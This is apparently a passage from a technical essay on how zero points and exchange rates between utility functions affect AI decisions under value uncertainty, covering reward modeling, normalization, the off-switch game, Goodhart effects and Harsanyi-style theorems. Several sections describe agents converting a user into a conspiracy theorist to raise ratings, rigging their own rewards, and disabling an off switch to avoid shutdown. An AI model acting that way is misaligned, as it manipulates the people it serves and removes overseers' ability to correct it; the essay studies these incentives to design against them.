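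The same incentive arises when an AI system can change a person's values. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe a system that can show conspiracy theories to a user called Bob. Bob at first rates this at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates it at 100 each time. A system that maximizes the sum of Bob's ratings as he gives them will convert him whenever it plans more than two steps ahead. They also prove that, with two reward functions and a one-way change between them, influence increases the total reward over a long enough period if the average reward after the change is higher than the best average without it. The two averages come from different reward functions, so the comparison depends on both zero points. If we subtract 200 from every rating the converted Bob gives, he still wants conspiracy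 theories, but the system has no reason to convert him.

Designers can try to remove the agent's influence over what it learns. Armstrong and colleagues compare two instructions. The first tells an agent to maximize the reward that someone will write in an envelope in an hour's time. The second tells it to maximize the reward that someone would have written if nobody had turned the agent on. The agent can rig the first by writing its own reward, but doing this under the second gives it no information about what would have been written without it.

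Armstrong's 2015 proposal uses constants deliberately. When the agent switches from utility function u to v, its new function is

v − E(v | switch) + E(u | no switch),

where E stands for the expected value at the time of the switch. The first two terms cancel in expectation, so the agent expects the same total whether or not it switches, and it gains nothing by causing or preventing the change. Adding 10 to v raises both v and E(v | switch) by 10, so the zero point no longer matters. Multiplying v by a positive number doesn't create an incentive either. The price is that the agent plans as if its current values will last, and Armstrong notes that it would sacrifice anything it may value later for a tiny gain now.

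### Worst-case rules

Some planners choose the option whose lowest value across the hypotheses is highest, a rule called maximin. This rule depends on the zero points even when the credences are fixed. In the table, each pair gives an option's values under two hypotheses. The rows differ only in the constants added to each hypothesis's values.

| Zero point | Option A | Option B | Maximin choice | Average at equal credences |
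|---|---|---|---|---|
| As first written | (10, 2) | (1, 3) | A | A wins by 4 |
| B worth 0 on both | (9, −1) | (0, 0) | B | A wins by 4 |
| A worth 0 on both | (0, 0) | (−9, 1) | A | A wins by 4 |

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues ran into this problem in *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), with a robot that treats its programmed reward function as evidence about what the designer wanted. The designer writes a reward for grass and dirt and forgets about lava. Reward functions that punish lava would have produced the same good behaviour in training, so the robot considers them likely too. It samples several possible reward functions and plans for the worst of them.

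In an appendix, they point out that adding a constant to the features that determine reward doesn't affect a plan that maximizes expected reward, but can change a worst-case plan. If the shift gives one of two actions a value of 0 on every sampled function, the robot takes that action unless the other is better on every function. They conclude that rewards need a reference point and tried three. Giving the initial state the value 0 makes the robot stay where it is when it is very unsure. Giving the average features of its behaviour in training the value 0 makes it fall back on that behaviour. The third method raises e to the power of each possible trajectory's reward, adds up the results, and subtracts the logarithm of that sum from the reward function. This roughly corrects for how much reward is available on each function.

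The training average worked best as the reference point in a preliminary comparison. The researchers attributed this to the similarity of the training and test maps, which usually let the robot find a route like the ones it knew, and they expected the right choice to depend on the situation. The reference point mattered less than whether the robot took the minimum separately at each step or once for the whole trajectory.

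Some later risk-averse planners drop the reference point. Liampas (2023), in *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, scores each state by its lowest sampled reward, or by the average of its sampled rewards minus a multiple of their variance. The variance version depends on the zero points as well as the units. In the first row of the table, the average minus the variance is 6 − 16 = −10 for A and 2 − 1 = 1 for B, so B wins. In the last row, it is 0 for A and −4 − 25 = −29 for B, so A wins.

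The problem has come up again in training language models. A reward model scores a language model's responses, and developers usually train it on people's choices between two responses to the same prompt. In the standard Bradley–Terry model of such choices, the probability that people prefer one response depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding the same constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change how well the scores fit the data. More data doesn't determine this constant. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) proves that with enough comparisons the estimated rewards converge to the true ones only up to an additive constant.

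The arbitrary constant in each reward model's scores is harmless when a developer averages several models to rank responses to a single prompt. But *Helping or Herding?* (2023) points out that the minimum or median of the models' scores is meaningless if each model has its own constant. Its solution is to add a small training penalty on the square of the sum of the two scores in each preference pair, which pulls their midpoint toward 0.

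The zero point also matters when a system selects the best responses from a pool covering many prompts. *Poolwise* (2026) tested subtracting a reference score for each prompt before selection. The rankings within each prompt stayed the same, but the quality of the selected responses fell. Between 29 and 102 fewer of the 454 selected responses came from the third of prompts with the best candidates. The original zero points evidently carried some information about which prompts had good responses.

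### When normalization turns a zero point into a unit

Even with fixed credences and a weighted sum, a badly designed normalization rule can make the agent's choice depend on each function's zero point. Suppose two equally likely hypotheses assign the values (1, 2, 3) and (1010, 1005, 1000) to three options. To stop the large numbers from dominating, we might divide each function by its largest absolute value. This gives (0.333, 0.667, 1) and (1, 0.995, 0.990), which average to (0.667, 0.831, 0.995), so the agent chooses the third option.

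But most of each large number was a constant 1,000. If we subtract that constant from the second function, we get (10, 5, 0), and dividing then gives (1, 0.5, 0). The averages are now (0.667, 0.583, 0.5), so the first option has the highest.

The constant still cancels, but it has already changed the scale factor. The rule sets a_i to 1 divided by the largest absolute value of v_i, so the further a function's values lie from zero, the less its differences count. In the example, the second hypothesis favours the first option over the third by 10, while the first hypothesis favours the third by 2. With equal credences, the first option beats the third if the exchange rate a_2/a_1 is above 0.2. The rule sets the rate at 3/1010, or about 0.003, before the subtraction and at 3/10 after it. Without the subtraction, the agent would prefer the first option to the third only if its credence in the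 second hypothesis were above 98.5%.

To avoid this fault, a normalization rule must calculate its scale factors from differences between values, since adding a constant doesn't change a difference. Range normalization does this. It turns the two functions into (0, 0.5, 1) and (1, 0.5, 0), so the three options tie at equal credences.

### Rewards that add up over time

In reinforcement learning, an agent usually receives a reward at each time step and aims to maximize the total. Adding c to each step's reward adds c·T to the total, where T is the number of steps. If every episode has the same length, every total changes by the same amount and their ranking stays the same. If episodes differ in length, the ranking can change. For example, if a robot can either finish a task in 3 steps for a total reward of 1 or wander for 100 steps for a total of 0, finishing is better. Adding 0.1 to each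 step's reward makes wandering better, because its total rises to 10 while the total for finishing rises only to 1.3.

Designers sometimes use this effect on purpose. Liampas subtracts a fixed amount at each step so that the robot prefers shorter routes, and the penalty of 0.1 per move in the banker and doctor grid world does the same.

A per-step constant adds different amounts to outcomes of different lengths, so it can change the agent's preferences, which is consistent with the uniqueness theorem. In the mixture, a bonus of c native units per step on hypothesis i adds p_i·a_i·c·T to the value of an episode of T steps. A bonus on a single hypothesis can therefore lead the agent to prolong its episodes, even though the credences are fixed.

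The effect disappears if the process never ends and the agent discounts each step's reward by a factor γ below 1. The constant c then adds the same amount, c + γ·c + γ²·c + … = c/(1 − γ), to every policy's total discounted reward. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) defines two reward functions as equivalent if they differ only by a positive factor and a term of the form γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ gives each state a number and the agent moves from s to s′. Equivalent functions have the same optimal policies in endless, discounted problems. If Φ has the same value k everywhere, the term is (γ − 1)·k, so every constant shift is a special case.

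We can describe a finite episode in the same way by adding a final state that the agent never leaves. Stopping the sum at the end of the episode is the same as giving that state a reward of 0 forever. Adding c to the reward at every earlier step, but not in the final state, therefore changes how good it is to be active compared with being finished.

People's comparisons between two equally long stretches of behaviour can't settle this, because adding a constant to every step changes both totals by the same amount. Including steps after the end of an episode in the training data can help. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) studies a learned function that approximates how much worse each action is than the best one available, so its highest value in every state should be 0. Adding the post-episode steps brought those highest values closer to 0.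 When the researchers set them to exactly 0 in 90 small grid worlds, using the function as a reward worked as well as choosing the action it scored highest.

### Is any zero point principled?

Whether an agent needs a principled zero point depends on its decision rule. The table shows how changing one hypothesis's utility function, while keeping the others fixed, affects each rule.

| Decision rule | Adding a constant | Multiplying by a positive number |
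|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, fixed credences | No effect | Can change the choice |
| Weighted sum, acts affect the credences | Can change the choice | Can change the choice |
| Highest worst-case value | Can change the choice | Can change the choice |
| Highest worst-case gain over a reference option | No effect | Can change which improvement wins |
| Weighted sum after dividing by the largest absolute value | Can change the choice | No effect |
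| Any efficient policy that every hypothesis ranks at least as high as inaction | No effect | No effect |

Carroll and colleagues propose the rule in the last row for people whose values may change. It needs neither a zero point nor a unit because it compares each policy with inaction separately on each reward function. But it is often very conservative, and in Bob's case only inaction passes. When several policies pass, the rule doesn't choose among them.

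When a rule measures gains from a reference option, the choice of reference determines what the agent falls back on when the hypotheses disagree. There are reasons for each of the usual choices, but none suits every situation. Staying put is sensible for a robot on a lawn but dangerous for a car on a motorway. The average of past training works only if the new situation resembles the old ones. Inaction is hard to define in practice, as Carroll and colleagues acknowledge, though it seems neutral. Using shutdown as the zero requires judging whether a moment of activity is better or worse than none.

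Economists face a similar choice when they infer people's rewards from their behaviour. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes several conventions. One gives one particular action a reward of 0 in every state, as in a 1987 model of when to replace an engine. Another sets the average reward across all actions to 0. If a dataset also records outcomes, the analyst can instead set the average reward of the observed behaviour to match them. This bases the level on a measurement, but the outcomes must be measured on the scale of the reward.

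If an agent can influence its own values, removing its incentive to do so requires setting each function's zero at the amount the agent expects to achieve on that function, as Armstrong's correction does. A zero that merely looks neutral leaves the incentive in place. In the banker and doctor grid world, collecting nothing scores 0 on both functions, apart from the penalty for moving, but the agent still steers toward the banker function because 10 is more than 1. The zero that removes the incentive depends on the agent's abilities and circumstances as well as on the values themselves, so it has to move whenever the agent's prospects change.

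## Does uncertainty about values still make an agent cautious if the units are arbitrary?

Many AI safety researchers want agents to be unsure of their values. People usually can't write down exactly what they want from an AI system, so they give it a measurable proxy. By Goodhart's law, a measure stops measuring well once it becomes a target, and a system that is certain of its proxy has no reason to listen when people object to the results. An agent that treats the proxy as one value hypothesis among several might hedge between them, ask before doing anything drastic, and accept correction. Whether it does depends on how much is at stake under each hypothesis, and comparing those stakes requires exchange rates between the hypotheses' units.

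### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) formalizes this hope. A robot is considering an action worth U_a to a human, but it doesn't know U_a. It can act without consulting the human, for a payoff of U_a, or switch itself off, for a payoff of 0. It can also announce the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

A rational human lets the robot go ahead exactly when U_a is at least 0, so waiting yields U_a if the action is good and 0 if it is bad. The robot therefore never does worse by waiting, and it does strictly better if it thinks the action could be good or bad. Waiting has this advantage only because the human's choice depends on U_a. If the robot treats the off switch as a random event unrelated to U_a, the value of waiting is an average of U_a and 0, which can't exceed the larger of the two.

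The game measures every possible U_a in one unit, but this first result doesn't need a common unit. If the human is rational and fully informed, and waiting for their advice loses nothing, then waiting is at least as good as either alternative on every hypothesis. It is therefore at least as good in expectation, however the hypotheses' utilities are scaled relative to each other.

Human error changes this. When the human sometimes makes the wrong choice and the robot's belief about U_a follows a normal distribution, the robot's incentive to wait is

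σ²·E[π′] − |μ|·Pr(C).

Here μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the robot's belief, E[π′] is the average rate at which the human's chance of approving rises with U_a, and Pr(C) is the chance that the human overrules the robot's best guess. A confident robot with an unreliable overseer won't wait for approval, which is sometimes the right choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which should not let the toddler switch it off. Because μ and σ² both combine payoffs from different hypotheses, rescaling one hypothesis's payoffs changes both and can change the robot's decision.

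### When asking has a price

Suppose an act is worth +4 on hypothesis A, which has a credence of 0.9, and −4 on hypothesis B, which has a credence of 0.1. Doing nothing is worth 0 on both. The agent can also ask a human who knows which hypothesis is right, and then act only if the answer is A. Asking costs 0.3 on each native scale. If we leave A's scale alone and multiply B's by s, the options are worth

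acting: 0.9·4 − 0.1·4·s = 3.6 − 0.4·s

asking: 0.9·3.7 − 0.1·0.3·s = 3.33 − 0.03·s.

Asking beats acting when 0.37·s is greater than 0.27, which means that s must be above about 0.73.

| s | Acting | Asking | Best option | Credence in B below which the agent acts without asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.56 | 3.33 | Act | 45% |
| 0.5 | 3.40 | 3.32 | Act | 14% |
| 1 | 3.20 | 3.30 | Ask | 7.5% |
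| 10 | −0.40 | 3.03 | Ask | 0.8% |
| 200 | −76.40 | −2.67 | Do nothing | 0.04% |

The agent defers when s = 1 and goes ahead on its own when s = 0.5, even though its credences and its preferences on each hypothesis are the same in both cases. Above about s = 111, it does nothing, because even asking loses too much utility on B.

Mistakes by the human have a similar effect. If asking carries no penalty but the human answers wrongly one time in ten under either hypothesis, asking is worth 3.24 − 0.04·s, which is better than acting only if s is above 1.

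Hadfield-Menell and colleagues advise designers to represent an agent's uncertainty accurately, because an overconfident agent is hard to correct and an underconfident one is ineffective. In *The Veto Variable* (2026), deference likewise requires that the agent's uncertainty about the objective is calibrated and that the human's interventions are reasonably rational signals of that objective. But calibration concerns credences, so the agents with s = 1 and s = 0.5 could both be perfectly calibrated.

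A penalty for asking the person also needs a scale. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) re-prove the off-switch results for a robot that learns a person's utility function from their choices. When they add a penalty for communication, they define it relative to the scale of that utility function. They suggest, as one convenient option, making it proportional to the absolute value of the status quo's utility. The penalty then depends on where the zero point is set, since it is zero if the status quo has utility 0 but large if we add 100 to the utility of every outcome.

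They also ran 1,000 simulations in which a robot saw 30 noisy choices and then decided whether to act, defer or do nothing. A robot that kept only its best estimate of the utility function never deferred, which supports their claim that a robot has to represent its uncertainty. But they drew all the utility functions from one family of statistical models and fixed the noise in the person's choices at 1, so the possible functions already had a common scale.

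Other recent work on assistance games, in which a human and an AI share a reward function that only the human knows, also starts with a given scale. A proof in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1. This limits the size of the rewards but doesn't fix the exchange rates, since a function that runs from 0 to 0.1 meets the condition as well as one that runs from 0 to 1. *AssistanceZero* (2025) extends the approach from around ten possible reward parameters to about 10^400. Nobody could judge that many exchange rates one at a time, so they have to come from the formula that turns the parameters into rewards.

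### The mixture as one more objective

Uncertainty about values doesn't in itself make an agent cautious if the agent can't learn more about them. As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out, an agent that can't learn about its reward function behaves exactly as if that function were the average of the candidates. Without the human in the example, the agent has a utility function on which the act is worth 3.6 − 0.4·s. It acts whenever s is below 9, and it pursues this function as hard as it would any other.

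*When Goodharting is optimal* (Armstrong, 2019) describes a robot that can stand on a left or a right square. One reward function gives 1 for each turn on the left, and the other gives 1 for each turn on the right. If the robot has 50.1% credence in the first and 49.9% in the second, it goes left and stays there forever. If we multiply the second function by 1.005, the robot goes right and stays there forever. It never needs to divide its time between the squares, whatever the relative scale of the two functions.

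Armstrong defends the robot's behaviour. Someone who cared only about the right square, and didn't yet know which function would get the higher credence, would approve of this policy because moving back and forth wastes turns. But they would approve only if they also expected the functions to have comparable scales. If the robot's designers had written the right-hand function in units a hundred times larger, so that each turn counted as 0.01, an even chance of that function getting the higher credence would be worth very little to that person.

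Demski (2019), in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, argues that averaging several flawed proxies produces another function that is somewhat but not quite right, and that it would probably also fail under strong optimization. The incentive to hedge is weak, because an agent will accept a terrible result on one function for moderate gains on many others. A function's weight sets the rate at which the agent trades it against the others, but doesn't guarantee it any share of the resources. An agent that gives equal weight to paperclips and staples won't devote half its resources to each if specializing is more efficient.

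Demski suggests that the true utility function is guaranteed some influence only if its weight is above 1/2. This threshold makes sense only if every function has the same range.

Telling an agent that its proxy may be wrong doesn't by itself make it cautious. Armstrong's *All I know is Goodhart* (2019) writes the true utility function as U = V + W, where V is the proxy and W is the error. If W and −W are always equally likely, the possible errors cancel and the agent maximizes V. The post requires V and W to be actual functions, because adding two functions known only up to positive affine transformation gives a·V + b·W + c, with three free constants instead of the usual two.

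The errors stop cancelling once the agent knows that maximizing V would do worse, by the true standard, than some default policy, because this knowledge rules out more possible errors on one side than on the other. A commenter objected that the agent might find a different policy that scores almost as well on V and is just as harmful, and Armstrong agreed that a single piece of information can't do much.

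### Putting the caution into the hypotheses

In other posts, Armstrong looks for caution in the shape of the candidate functions. In *Using expected utility for Good(hart)* (2018), an agent divides a budget of 1,000 among 1,005 variables, with diminishing returns on each. It knows five variables that people care about, and it knows that people also care about 100 of the others, but not which 100. If it maximizes the average of the five, it ignores the rest. If it maximizes the expected average of all 105, it also uses some of the budget on the others, but it leaves a variable close to 0 if raising it takes 40 times as much of the budget. It protects these hard-to-raise variables only when each candidate function equals the value of the lowest variable that people care about, and when there are enough of them that people probably care about at least one.

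The hypotheses in this model all use the same formula and differ only in which variables count, so equal scale factors seem natural. Scoring by the lowest variable also depends on zero points, as worst-case planning does, because it compares the levels of different variables.

Armstrong (2019), in *Defeating Goodhart and the "closest unblocked strategy" problem*, applies the idea to a robot crossing a room. The robot loses 1 for each turn and 100 for running over a baby, so without further guidance it avoids the baby but crushes vases. Armstrong's solution is to tell it that people value about one in six kinds of object, and that it loses 10 for crushing a valued one. Crushing an unknown object then has an expected penalty of 10/6, or about 1.7 turns, so the robot will make a one-turn detour to avoid it. If the designers had set the penalty at 5, the expected penalty would be about 0.8 turns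 and the robot would drive over the object. The model can express these penalties in turns because a turn has the same penalty on every hypothesis.

Diminishing returns can remove some of the dependence on scale. Armstrong changes the left and right squares so that each further turn on a square is worth slightly less than the one before. The best policy then keeps returning to both squares, for any discount rate and any credences above zero. A scale factor affects choice just as a credence does, so this must also hold at every exchange rate. The exchange rate affects only how the robot divides its time.

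The same post lists conditions under which people needn't worry too much about Goodhart effects from a mixture. The candidates must include the ideal function and not unfairly penalize its probability, the model must include any diminishing returns, and the functions must be normalized. Without normalization, the agent puts its effort into whichever functions reach high values most easily. Armstrong thinks any standard normalization would solve this problem, although each adds small distortions.

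### How wide is the safe band?

One possible reply is that a rough scale is good enough. When Demski objected that a mixture could sacrifice the true function, Armstrong answered in the post's comments that the losses would probably be limited if that function falls steeply whenever some key variable is lost. *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* (2021) develops this answer. Leaving out a variable, or failing to notice that it is essential, can be disastrous, while getting a constant factor wrong tends to have a small effect.

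The asking example partly supports this. With a loss of 4 on B, the range of s in which the agent asks or does nothing starts at 0.73, uncomfortably close to s = 1. With a loss of 40, it starts at about 0.07, and with a loss of 400, at about 0.007. If the possible loss on B is large enough, the agent will be cautious even if someone has misjudged the exchange rate by a factor of 100.

Broad uncertainty also helps keep the agent cautious. Suppose it has credence 0.5 in A and divides the rest equally among five hypotheses on which the act is worth −4. It then acts without asking only if the five scale factors add up to less than about 0.41. A single factor above that level makes it cautious, so the designers would have to underestimate all five for the agent to act without asking.

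But a normalization rule can lead to exactly that kind of mistake, because it treats every hypothesis alike. Under range normalization, a loss of 400 on B counts the same as a gain of 4 on A, so making the catastrophe worse on B's native scale no longer widens the band. If the credence in A is raised to 0.95, the agent will act without asking, however large the loss on B is. The reply therefore assumes that large losses stay large after normalization.

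Steep losses limit how far an error in scale moves the agent's behaviour, but the harm according to B can still grow in proportion to the error. Suppose the agent chooses how far to push some policy, and pushing it by x is worth x on A and −e^x on B. With credences of 0.9 in A and 0.1 in B, and B multiplied by a scale factor s, the best choice is x = ln(9/s). If s falls from 1 to 0.001, x rises only from 2.2 to 9.1. But the loss on B is e^x = 9/s, so it grows from 9 to 9,000 of B's native units.

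### Fully updated deference

Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that deference based on uncertainty won't last. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) presents the argument as a reply by MIRI, Yudkowsky's organization, to CHAI, Stuart Russell's AI alignment group at Berkeley. The agent defers because people know something about its objective that it doesn't. Once it has learned all it can by observing them, it has no further reason to defer. An agent that foresees this may avoid being shut down now, so that it can finish learning the objective and pursue it on its own.

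Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge the gap this argument relies on. In their game, the human's decision about the off switch is the robot's only source of information. If the robot had other sources, it might disable the switch, learn from those sources, and then decide.

This part of the argument needs no common unit. In the asking example, suppose the agent can disable its off switch and find out the answer for itself, losing 0.1 instead of 0.3. Working alone is then better under both hypotheses, giving 3.9 instead of 3.7 on A and −0.1 instead of −0.3 on B, so the agent prefers it at every exchange rate. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) finds a related problem when the human and the AI each see only part of the situation. An AI that is trying to help may still have reasons to disable its off switch, and a fully informed AI never needs to defer.

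Exchange rates matter again when some of the uncertainty can't be resolved. In Yudkowsky's argument, the agent averages over the remaining uncertainty and then behaves as if it had a fixed utility function. That average is a mixture, so the resulting function depends on the scale factors, which also affect how soon the agent stops deferring. In the table, an agent with s = 10 keeps asking until its credence in B falls below 0.8%, while an agent with s = 0.1 already acts alone when its credence in B is 40%.

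Defenders of value uncertainty reply that an agent isn't a danger to people if it resists a mistaken shutdown because it has correctly learned what they want. On this view, the real risk is that the agent's hypotheses never included the right values. Astral Codex Ten describes an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour and is unsure only about the colour. All its hypotheses favour paperclips, so changing the exchange rates between them wouldn't help.

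### Deference without value uncertainty

Several recent proposals don't rely on uncertainty to produce deference. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) objects that the off-switch result assumes an agent that is already trying to optimize a human's utility function, and building such an agent is a difficult open problem. It instead modifies any given goal so that an agent pursuing it accepts updates. *The Veto Variable* mentions the philosopher Elliott Thornley's proposal for an agent with incomplete preferences that is neutral between futures of different lengths. Such an agent would not need to be uncertain about its objective.

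*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives deference a separate utility function and ranks it above the task. Benavoli and colleagues also give a shutdown instruction strict priority over everything else the robot is doing. Rescaling the task's utility by any finite factor then cannot make disobedience worthwhile, because there is no exchange rate between obedience and the task.

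Strict priority breaks the Continuity axiom, and obedience doesn't guarantee good results. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* proves that corrigibility, meaning responsiveness to human correction, and net benefit to humans are logically independent. When nobody is giving instructions, an agent that is unsure what its task should be still needs exchange rates to weigh the candidates against each other.

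## Can rational preferences reveal the missing exchange rates?

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem turns a consistent ranking of lotteries into a utility function. Each value hypothesis supplies one such ranking, but an agent that is unsure which hypothesis is right also has to rank its options overall. Several writers have applied the theorem to this overall ranking too. If the overall ranking satisfies the theorem's axioms, it implies the exchange rates between hypotheses that the separate rankings leave open.

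### Lotteries over hypotheses and outcomes

The second application needs prizes that combine a hypothesis with an outcome, such as "I eat a hamburger, and eating meat is harmless" or "I eat a hamburger, and eating meat is seriously wrong." A lottery assigns a probability to each of these pairs, and the agent ranks the lotteries.

*An attempt at preference uncertainty using VNM*, a LessWrong post from 2013, tries to find the exchange rates from the preferences of someone choosing between a hamburger and a salad. It assumes that a person who is certain of one moral theory should prefer whatever that theory ranks higher. The utility of outcome x if theory i is correct must then be a_i·v_i(x) + b_i, a positive affine transformation of the theory's own utility v_i(x). The constants b_i drop out because the post assumes that acts don't change which theory is correct, and we can set one scale factor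 a_i to 1. With n theories, n − 1 scale factors remain. To find them, the person has to describe n − 1 independent cases in which they would be indifferent.

Suppose the hamburger is better by 1 unit if eating meat is harmless, and the salad is better by 1 unit if eating meat is wrong. A diner who would be indifferent between the meals at a 1% credence that eating meat is wrong has an exchange rate of 99, because 0.99·1 = 0.01·99. A diner who would be indifferent at 50% has an exchange rate of 1. The two diners agree about which meal is better under each theory and differ only in the exchange rate they use between the theories.

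A commenter on the post concluded that the theories' separate preferences don't determine how bad a mistake is under one theory compared with another. If a ranking of pairs satisfies the axioms, multiplying all the utilities under one theory by ten gives a new ranking that also satisfies them and still agrees with each theory taken alone. The post's author replied that this was half the point, and that the scale factors are free parameters people have to set by thinking about cases.

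Another commenter called this a cop-out, since the people who need help are those with no idea how the theories compare. The author answered that someone who really has no preferences between theories can use any scale, and that anyone uneasy about this has such preferences after all. That answer seems inadequate, because unease about an exchange rate of a million shows only that the person rejects a rate that high, which leaves every lower rate open.

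### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that an overall ranking of this kind has to be a weighted sum. Harsanyi's theorem was about a society and its members, but it works equally well with hypotheses in place of members. It has three premises:

- Each hypothesis's ranking of lotteries satisfies the four axioms.
- The overall ranking of the same lotteries satisfies them too.
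- The overall ranking respects unanimity. If two lotteries are equally good on every hypothesis, they are equally good overall. If one is at least as good on every hypothesis and better on at least one, it is better overall.

It follows that the overall ranking maximizes a sum of the hypotheses' utility functions, each multiplied by a positive weight.

The proof for two hypotheses represents each lottery as a point whose coordinates are its expected utilities, v_1 and v_2, on those hypotheses. Two lotteries at the same point are equally good on both hypotheses, so by unanimity they are equally good overall. The overall utility V therefore depends only on the point.

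Now use a biased coin to choose between two lotteries. The mixture's point lies on the straight line between their points. Because the overall ranking satisfies the axioms, V for the mixture is the average of the two original values of V, weighted by the coin's probabilities. So V changes at a constant rate along every straight line, and a function of two coordinates that does this must have the form

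V = w_1·v_1 + w_2·v_2 + c.

Finally, suppose two lotteries are equally good on the second hypothesis, but one is better on the first. Such lotteries exist unless the two utilities always rise and fall together or always move in opposite directions. Unanimity makes the lottery that is better on the first hypothesis better overall, so w_1 must be positive. The same argument applies to w_2.

The agent's overall ranking determines the sizes of the weights. In Mennen's example, with the step from A to B as the unit, B is better than the lottery by 0.6 on the first hypothesis and worse by 1 on the second. If an agent is indifferent between B and the lottery overall, then 0.6·w_1 = 1·w_2, so w_2/w_1 is 0.6. The premises require the agent to use the same weights in every choice, but they allow any positive ratio between those weights.

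### What the premises exclude

As Riedener points out in *Uncertain Values* (2021), the premises rule out several rivals to averaging. Following the most probable theory violates unanimity, because that theory may rank two options as equal when another theory prefers one of them. Using the other theory to break such ties restores unanimity but violates Continuity, because any chance of a gain on the most probable theory, however small, then outweighs every gain on the other.

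Risk aversion across hypotheses violates Independence. In one of Riedener's examples, the first option is worth 0 on one theory and 31 on another, and the second option is worth 30 on the first theory and 0 on the other. A risk-averse agent with equal credences might average the square roots of these values, which would score the options at about 2.8 and 2.7. A coin toss between them has an expected value of 15 on the first theory and 15.5 on the other, which gives a score of about 3.9. The agent therefore prefers the toss to either option. An agent using the Tchebycheff rule can have the same preference.

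In Harsanyi's original setting, unanimity is the premise philosophers dispute most. Riedener discusses an argument by Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve, who compare giving two people 20 units of well-being each with a coin toss that gives one 31 and the other 10. Each person gets 20.5 on average from the toss, so it is better for both. An egalitarian can still object that the toss is certain to end in inequality. Riedener sees no good parallel to this objection for hypotheses, and it is hard to think of one, since a moral theory has no claim to be treated as well as its rivals.

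The first premise is more problematic. It limits the theorem to agents whose hypotheses all satisfy the axioms, which excludes, for example, any hypothesis on which some outcomes are infinitely valuable. An agent certain of such a hypothesis should presumably follow it, and the agent's overall ranking would then break the axioms too. Riedener thinks we should give some credence to such hypotheses, and concludes that the axioms can't be fully general requirements on choice under uncertainty about values.

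### Riedener's theorem

Harsanyi's theorem keeps the credences fixed. Riedener extends the argument to lotteries over pairs, which can give the hypotheses different probabilities. The hypotheses are axiologies, theories of which outcomes are better than others. Riedener assumes that each axiology and the ranking of lotteries over pairs satisfy the axioms, and that this ranking respects unanimity between any two lotteries that give the axiologies the same probabilities.

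It follows that a single function u(i, x), where i is the axiology and x the outcome, represents all the axiologies and the overall ranking at once. This function is unique up to one positive affine transformation of the whole function. It therefore has one arbitrary scale factor and one arbitrary constant, instead of the n of each needed to represent n axiologies separately, so the overall ranking determines every exchange rate.

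One of Riedener's examples shows how to find an exchange rate between two theories. On the first, animal welfare is as valuable as human welfare, and on the second, it is half as valuable. Suppose each theory has a probability of 1/2. In one prospect, a woman dies if the first theory is true, and in another, she dies if the second is true. Someone who finds these prospects equally bad thinks that her death is as bad on the first theory as on the second. If they were indifferent only when the first theory had a probability of 2/3, they would think her death twice as bad on the second.

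The exchange rate can change what a person should do. Suppose the same person could become a vegan, which would raise animal welfare by 10 units and lower human welfare by 6. This is a gain of 4 on the first theory and a loss of 1 on the second. With credences of 1/3 and 2/3, and with human welfare equally valuable on both theories, the expected gain is 4/3 − 2/3 = 2/3. The person should therefore go vegan, even though the theory on which this is worse is twice as likely to be true. If a unit of human welfare were worth less than half as much on the first theory as on the second, the person should go on eating meat.

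Whether an ordinary act kills Maria does not depend on which moral theory is true. Riedener replies that prospects with this dependence are unnatural but conceivable, because a trustworthy demon who knows the true axiology could build a button that kills her only if a particular theory is true. A theory of choice under uncertainty should therefore cover such prospects.

The theorem also needs comparisons between lotteries that give the axiologies different probabilities. Riedener notes that nobody can choose between helping an animal when one axiology is true and helping it when another is true, but thinks one can still be better. These comparisons fix the zero points as well as the units. They would matter to an agent that can change which values are right for it, like the household robot whose owner's answer sets its goal.

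Riedener finds Completeness the hardest axiom to defend. Suppose one theory values only beauty and another only welfare. Under uncertainty between them, neither a given gain in beauty nor a given gain in welfare may seem better, and adding a little more beauty may not change that. If the two gains were equal in value, the extra beauty would make the first gain better. Riedener therefore proves a version of the theorem without Completeness. This version yields a set of utility functions instead of one, and so a range of exchange rates. One option is at least as good as another only if it has at least as high an expected value on every function in the set.

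The range could in principle include every positive number, so that the agent could prefer an option only when no hypothesis opposed it. Riedener argues against this with an extreme case. A person has 99% credence that all welfare matters and 1% credence that only human welfare does. They can either give a million mammals long, happy lives or spare one human a hangnail and leave the mammals in agony. Helping the mammals is surely better. Denying this would mean allowing an exchange rate so high that a hangnail on the human-only view outweighs 99 times the mammals' agony on the view that all welfare matters. The case excludes absurd exchange rates but leaves a wide range of others.

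### Why choices do not separate credence from scale

In an ordinary choice, every option comes with the same credences. An agent's preferences among such options reveal only the products p_i·a_i, the effective weights before we divide by their total. Take any other probabilities q_i that are positive for the same hypotheses. Then

p_i·u_i = q_i·(p_i/q_i)·u_i.

An agent with credences q_i and utility functions (p_i/q_i)·u_i therefore makes exactly the same choices. The agent that was indifferent in Mennen's example, with w_2/w_1 = 0.6, could have any of these combinations:

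| Credence in the second hypothesis | Exchange rate a_2/a_1 |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5.4 |
| 37.5% | 1 |
| 50% | 0.6 |
| 90% | 0.067 |

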